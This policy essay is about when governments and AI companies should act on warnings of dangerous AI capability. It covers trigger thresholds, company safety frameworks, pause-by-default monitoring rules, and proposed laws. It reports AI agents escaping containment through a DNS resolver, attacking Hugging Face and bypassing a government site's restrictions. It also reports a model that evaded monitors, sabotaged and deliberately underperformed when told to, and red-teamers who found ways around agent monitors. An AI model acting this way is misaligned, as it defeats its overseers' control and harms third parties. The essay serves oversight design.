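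### How early must the trigger be?

AI abilities keep growing while a government prepares its response. If the response time is R and the doubling time is d, they double R/d times before the precautions are ready. The trigger therefore belongs at

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−R/d)

If a response takes eight months and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, that length will double twice before the response is complete. The trigger should therefore be one quarter of the danger level. If the danger begins when models can complete 160-hour tasks, the response has to start when they can complete 40-hour tasks.

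Testers might not notice when models reached 40 hours, because METR's estimates of task length become unreliable above 16 hours. Until better tests exist, a government could start its response at 16 hours, which would leave about 13 months at the same rate of growth.

Response time includes the wait for the next test. If testers check models every three months, a model can cross the trigger up to three months before anyone notices, so an eight-month response can take 11 months in total. The trigger then falls to about 15% of the danger level. A government that prepares in advance and cuts its total response time to four months can wait until models reach half the danger level, which gives it more time to collect evidence.

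Growth is rarely this regular. Suppose the doubling time shortens from four months to two just after models reach the trigger. The danger arrives after four months, halfway through the eight-month response. If the doubling time lengthens to eight months instead, the danger takes 16 months to arrive and the precautions are ready eight months early. When being late is worse than being early, it makes sense to set the trigger using the fastest plausible doubling time. If that is two months, the trigger belongs at one sixteenth of the danger level.

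Ability can also grow in jumps. If each new model has twice the ability of the last, one model may be just below the trigger and the next almost double it. Halving the trigger, from a quarter of the danger level to an eighth, allows for one jump. Tests can also understate the danger, as in the model by Bova and colleagues. If testers typically see half of a model's true ability, they need to halve the trigger again.

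The cost rule can still help when nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins. Suppose models can complete 10-hour tasks, and experts think the danger is equally likely to begin at 40, 160 or 640 hours. A response that takes eight months to prepare would be ready just as models reached 40 hours if work started now. Any delay would leave a one in three chance of being too late, so the government should start now on measures that cost less than a third of the loss they would avert. It can postpone more expensive ones while researchers narrow the range.

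### What do company thresholds define?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of the companies set capability thresholds and check test results against them. They usually define a threshold by what someone could do with a model, not by a test score.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four capability thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it lets a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons without one of the few hundred specialists the work would otherwise require. The policy refers to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The third threshold covers models that could plausibly commit sabotage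 that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers models that automate or dramatically accelerate research.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create new ways. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

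These descriptions make clear what the companies fear, but they are hard to use as triggers. For example, nobody can calculate when a model has a quarter of the ability to replace a weapons specialist. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The decision therefore depends heavily on the company's judgment, and *Capability-Based Planning* found no reliable way for outsiders to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold.

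Anthropic's threshold for research is closer to a measurement because it depends on progress doubling in speed. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, because computing power and efficiency each grow threefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This threshold is late for an early warning, because a company whose effective computing power grew 40-fold in a year would be far above its old trend but still below the threshold.

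### How much margin do companies leave?

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep using its existing safeguards while a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible", but doesn't set any. Counting expected acceleration still allows some margin if Anthropic's forecasts are good.

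Google has gone further towards a graded system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* allowed the company to test more often, or change its tests' alert thresholds, if progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate. In the terms above, Google would adjust the trigger when the doubling time changed. In April 2026 it added a tier called Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to Google DeepMind (2025, since updated). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new tier but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

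*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a Chinese framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Under it, a developer approaching a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. The paper also describes Europe's voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when they will pass it. That estimate may be more useful than the risk level itself, because a government can compare it with how long it would need to respond.

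OpenAI's High level could serve as an early warning of Critical, but in cybersecurity it gave only about six months' notice. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out that a new model, Astra, was Critical. Six months may be long enough for a company to strengthen its own safeguards, but an organisation that needs eight months to replace vulnerable software would be exposed.

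### Changing the commitment

Companies write these policies, so they can change them. OpenAI moved persuasion outside its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Tests showing that a model had become much more persuasive would therefore no longer trigger the framework's safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready. The company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

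In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would prevent too little harm to justify its cost. This is reasonable if rivals are close behind and would not take similar precautions. But each leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. That situation may never arise, and if it does, Anthropic itself will judge whether the evidence is clear.

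### Acting on what OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all work in which the model acted as an agent.

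This reversed the burden of proof that had misled officials in January 2020. It also followed the cost rule, because pausing some internal work does much less harm than a major cyberattack, and OpenAI could resume the work if the suspicion proved wrong.

OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor and also used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, the model broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

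OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. The process took four weeks from suspicion to release. With abilities doubling every four months, a trigger at about 86% of the danger level would be early enough for a response that short. But OpenAI was strengthening its own safeguards, and it had begun some of them after the Hugging Face attack. Hospitals and water utilities can't repair their systems that quickly, so they need a much earlier trigger.

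OpenAI's trigger probably came late too. Its framework required safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, but tests revealed the danger only after much of that development was done. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company had not specified how it would respond to Critical capability. OpenAI was still defining stronger security requirements in August 2026.

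OpenAI now has a much more precise rule for individual alerts, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitors detect that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, staff investigating the alert of 27 June would probably have had to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers, but stopping a single test for an hour causes little disruption.

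However, the evidence for future decisions may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes perform sabotage or deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security rules less often, but a lack of alerts from monitoring is now less reassuring, so the company should investigate on weaker evidence.

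### Should governments wait for more evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, the evidence is already robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, and much thinner for others.

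In 2024 researchers including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted more research into risks, more openness from companies and better monitoring of harm, with policy aimed at the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. The best argument for their approach is that early rules can target the wrong thing, as Britain's influenza plan did. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power that California's law specifies, the law will not cover them.

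Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in 2025 that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence.

Both groups want companies to disclose more and researchers to study the risks, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rules that require testing and incident reports impose a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so governments need only weak evidence of danger to adopt them. A long ban on training more powerful models would impose a much larger burden and needs much stronger evidence. The dispute is hardest to settle for measures in between, such as requiring approval before each release, because people disagree about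 both the burden and the probability of harm.

Critics of waiting have the better argument when companies control the evidence. A government that promises to regulate only after a company's tests reveal a danger gives the company a reason not to look for one. Evidence also goes out of date. The International AI Safety Report relied on work published before December 2025, and OpenAI warned about Astra eight months later. If abilities double every four months, they had roughly quadrupled by then.

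But urgency alone can't justify every precaution. The cost rule will support almost any measure, even at a tiny probability, if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, and nobody can check a probability that rests on imagination. A warning should therefore come with a reason for its probability and a test whose result could lower it.

Companies have begun to accept some of the burden of proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those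 industries. A safety case avoids the need to prove danger before acting, but a company that writes and approves its own can still set the standard too low.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities change. This partly answers the worry about entrenching bad rules, although OpenAI has an interest in which safeguards governments choose. Governments also need a way to weaken or remove rules that don't work. A law could make a restriction expire on a set date unless new tests support it, so that officials could act on incomplete evidence without committing themselves indefinitely.

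## What would make institutions act on an AI warning?

In January 2020, England's chief medical officer thought the British response was proportionate unless the new virus began to spread between people. It was already spreading between people, and none of the UK's governments had a plan for a lockdown. Most proposals for responding to AI warnings try to settle in advance who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing.

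| Design | Who decides | What happens automatically | Pandemic failure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by default | A company's on-call staff | Work stops unless staff clear the alert | Officials waited for proof |
| Weekly risks council | One White House official | Nothing after the meeting | Nobody connected the clues |
| Coordinated disclosure | A government coordinator | Reports go to agencies that can respond | Warnings didn't reach people who could act |
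| Planning for many crises | Government planners | Nothing | Britain planned for influenza |
| China's graded emergencies | Local, then national officials | Higher levels unlock stronger measures | WHO had only one level of alarm |
| Outside assessors | The assessors, on what to publish | Nothing | Outsiders relied on Chinese officials |
| Protection for staff | The employee | The law bars retaliation | Police reprimanded doctors |
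| Approval before release | A regulator | No approval, no release | WHO's advice bound nobody |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Nothing announced | China did not notify WHO promptly |

In most of these designs, a busy or reluctant official can still leave a warning unanswered.

### Stopping unless the alert is false

OpenAI's August 2026 rule has the strongest default, because staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection.

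The rule was soon tested. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes how an agent working on a search task on 20 September reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. It did so by sending its queries through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours before someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff missed it by about two hours.

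Detection had improved a lot since the summer, when OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The weak point was now the shutdown. Companies could find faults in the shutdown process earlier by staging harmless break-ins and timing how long they take to stop the run.

The most serious objection to the rule is that it protects nobody if the monitors detect nothing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The detectors also examine a model's internal activity and actions, so they don't rely entirely on what it writes.

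Alarm fatigue could weaken the rule too. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts a day and 19 are false. Staff who have correctly dismissed those 19 will find it easy to dismiss the real one, especially if the research team wants to resume its run. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That would prevent tired staff from dismissing a real alert, but every false alarm would then interrupt a run, which would give engineers a reason to make the monitors less sensitive. A company can guard against both problems by having people outside the research team set the sensitivity and review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

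### Putting the clues together

A single alert may look harmless to the people who receive it. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposes that the government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what they should do now if it is true.

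Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario, what is not known, and concrete steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new law or agency. At CISA she ran a similar forum where rival companies shared information about cyber threats, but she says it lacked the regular schedule and consequences she now proposes.

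A meeting of this kind might have connected the family cluster seen at one Wuhan hospital with the laboratory result held by another on 27 December 2019. One accountable official would also make it harder for a leader's office to assume that some department has a plan. Meeting weekly is often enough to track capabilities that double every few months, but too slow when an AI agent is loose on a network.

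The council would still depend on what the companies chose to bring to it, and Easterly doesn't propose giving the official power to stop a model. Company leaders would sit beside the people meant to judge their products, and because the assessments would be classified, outsiders couldn't tell whether the officials had become too sympathetic to the companies. The council would also describe a frightening scenario every week, and almost none of these scenarios would happen. Unless each assessment included a probability and a specific request, the official might soon give the assessments as little attention as Congress gave yearly warnings about pandemics.

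A June 2024 proposal called for a permanent reporting channel, modelled loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone in a company, government or university who found a dangerous capability in a model would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies able to defend against that danger, with a lead agency named in advance for each type of danger. This was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability became public.

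The US government has adopted only fragments of this proposal. It was meant to build on a reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked seven months after the proposal. Trump's EO 14409 created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which serves part of the proposal's purpose for cyberattacks but would be little help to a company that discovered its model could help design a pathogen.

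Such a channel could also collect far too many reports. If the law is vague about what counts as dangerous, companies worried about liability will report everything, and the coordinator may overlook the report that matters. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law requiring cyber incidents to be reported, officials still had not settled which incidents qualify.

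### Preparing for more than one crisis

Whoever receives a warning from a coordinator needs a plan for acting on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes a way to write such plans without predicting which crisis will happen. Its example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power anyone would have to switch the model off.

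The method begins with four kinds of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This is meant to stop them from preparing repeatedly for one familiar threat, as happened when 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by the US emergency agency FEMA involved terrorism. For each scenario, planners then ask whether a government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

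In the pilot, existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis, but they were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities examined, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. These ratings are tentative because at most two people rated each capability.

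But a plan doesn't compel anyone to use it, or even to keep it up to date. Britain rehearsed for a MERS outbreak in 2016, but its pandemic plan was still designed for influenza in 2020. An exercise is more useful if a named minister has to fix each weakness it reveals by a set date and report to parliament on any that remain.

China already has a general system for deciding who takes charge in an emergency. Local governments handle smaller emergencies, and provincial or national authorities take over larger ones. Under the country's emergency-response law, officials issue warnings at four levels (blue, yellow, orange and red) and can take stronger measures at the higher levels. The national emergency plan issued in 2025 includes AI among the risks officials should prepare for.

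Grading emergencies by colour, from blue up to red, avoids the choice WHO's committee faced in January 2020 between a full alarm and none. But it depends on honest local reporting, and Wuhan's officials kept cases out of China's national system for reporting unexplained pneumonia. A city that depends on a successful AI company for jobs and taxes would have a similar reason to report a red emergency as blue. Assigning colours also requires a measure of severity, and AI incidents have no common unit for it.

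### Outsiders with access, and insiders who speak

The best way to prevent officials from hiding evidence is to let outsiders see it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

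Such access has already produced useful warnings. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents. The two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, which a tester with access only to the public model could not have discovered.

However, assessors can't stop anything, and they have access only as long as the company agrees. An organisation that depends on this access may hesitate to publish something embarrassing, even if nobody asks it to hold back. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, calls independent monitors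 inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. But Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can make every company accept them.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would be more independent if someone other than the company chose them, paid them and decided when they left. The government could charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself.

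Redactions need a limit too, because the public can't judge an assessment if the company removes the evidence behind it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help others repeat it. A regulator with security clearance could read the complete version and publish one sentence on whether the redactions change the conclusion.

Employees may notice problems before any assessor does. A law that protects them should cover honest mistakes, because early warnings are often partly wrong. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he shared a laboratory result that wrongly identified SARS. A law that protected reasonable belief, rather than only accurate warnings, would have covered him.

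Protecting employees who report problems doesn't oblige anyone to listen, though. What one OpenAI team saw in May didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July. An employee's report should go to both a manager and the outside assessors, and somebody should have to answer it in writing within a few days.

### The power to stop a model

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. More detailed proposals came later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December,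 according to Targeted News Service.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft in the House |
| Republican support | None reported | One backer, Celeste Maloy |
| Who decides | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Main control | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside companies |
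| Other powers | Blocking dangerous models | Blocking dangerous models and limiting how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act has the clearer default, since a company can't release its model if the regulator does nothing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law, even though EO 14409 rules out requiring a licence. But a rule that applies at release comes too late for models that cause harm during testing, such as the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a better chance of noticing such a model because they would be inside the company. That draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which gives companies a reason to be careful even when no evaluator is watching.

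Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 18-fold in that time. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the regulator issue temporary orders as soon as the law passes.

Either regulator would need enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised an earlier framework in which a government agency would test models before release but couldn't block them, and companies could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Under that framework, if the agency could test 12 models a year and companies submitted 20, eight would go out untested. The MONITOR Act's default would instead hold those eight back, including some that hospitals could use to find flaws in their own software. A short deadline that is automatically extended when early tests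 find something suspicious would reduce both problems.

Companies will try to influence these rules, as they are entitled to. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. He thinks it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Capture can also make rules too strict, if large companies support expensive requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. Publishing the drafts that companies send to legislators would help outsiders notice either kind of capture.

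A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems carry out AI research themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Measuring this trend restricts nobody, so it makes sense even if the danger is improbable. The bill would not specify what to do when the trend became alarming.

American law cannot stop a model in China. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

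A direct line between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's escaped agents attacked the other's power grid and the attack looked like a military operation. But each government would have reasons to stay silent, because reporting an incident reveals what its models can do. The International Health Regulations legally required China to report in 2019, but WHO still learned of the outbreak from other sources. Governments also can't pass on what companies haven't told them. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June 2026 and that the authorities heard about it only in September. The direct line would be more useful if each side agreed to report incidents within a day, even if it didn't yet know the cause, and not to treat an early report as an admission of fault.

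### What happened when companies stopped

In its first pause, announced in August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. It isolated its test environments from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring. Kahn reasonably concludes from the escape of 20 September that these changes were not enough.

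OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, this time covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. Before the pause could end, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then test the system again with simulated attacks. Setting conditions is better than setting a fixed two weeks, which can pass before anyone has solved the problem. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh training run instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped.

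Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release even when a company is competing hard. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was short. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra avoided a step backwards more than it produced a safer model.

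Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

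Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks. A figure that small is plausible because rivals keep training and Anthropic continues smaller experiments. But it only measures how much time the rest of the world gains. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let its next model escape, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later anywhere else.

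Companies would gain more time if they stopped together, but doing so could create antitrust problems. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's call to slow down, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a safety pause can look much like such an agreement to outsiders. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A government order that applied to every developer would address the competitive objection to pausing and much of the legal one. It would also make a mistaken pause far more harmful, so it needs stronger evidence than a company's decision to stop its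 own run.

### From a weak signal to a graded response

The designs work best together because each covers only some of the steps between signal and action. Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, and its monitors detect an agent sending messages to an outside server. Nobody knows whether this is a harmless fault or the start of an attack. The illustrative sequence below gives each decision an owner, a deadline and a default.

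| Deadline after the alert | Decision-maker | Decision | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Company's on-call security lead | Is the alert false? | The run stops |
| 24 hours | Company's head of safety | Can the run restart safely? | It stays off |
| 72 hours | Company's chief executive | What does the company tell the regulator? | Outside assessors send their own report |
| 7 days | Accountable White House official | Is an independent test unnecessary? | The test begins |
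| 21 days | Head of the regulator | Should the model remain unrestricted? | A 60-day restriction begins |
| 81 days | Head of the regulator | Does new evidence justify renewal? | The restriction ends |

The on-call lead can't rule out an attack, so the run stops after half an hour. By the next day, the head of safety has found similar messages in two other runs. The outside assessors receive the same records as the company's staff, so the regulator will hear about the problem even if the chief executive plays it down.

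By the end of the week, the official might put the chance that the model is dangerous at 15%, as in the earlier example with one fairly good signal. That is too low to justify a long ban but high enough to justify a test and some inexpensive preparation. The official orders the test and asks CISA to tell hospitals and water utilities which security updates to install first.

If an independent test of the same quality comes back positive two weeks later, the probability rises to about 77%, and the regulator bars the model's release and restricts its internal use to isolated computers. If the test comes back negative, the probability falls to about 2%, the regulator leaves the model unrestricted, and the company can restart the run with extra monitoring. The utilities will have spent some time on updates they needed anyway.

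Most alerts should never get this far. If a company has 1,000 a year, its staff might clear 950 within 30 minutes each and the head of safety another 40, leaving ten for the regulator, of which perhaps two or three would need independent tests. The official would see few enough cases to take each one seriously. If an attack were already under way, the company would warn the victim within an hour and telephone the official immediately rather than wait for the weekly meeting.

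OpenAI already has a version of the first step. The White House could create the official's role without Congress, as Easterly suggests, but giving the regulator power to restrict a model would require a law like the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act. That law should also include the last line of the table, because officials will find it easier to restrict a model based on incomplete evidence if they know the restriction will end after 60 days unless they can justify extending it.
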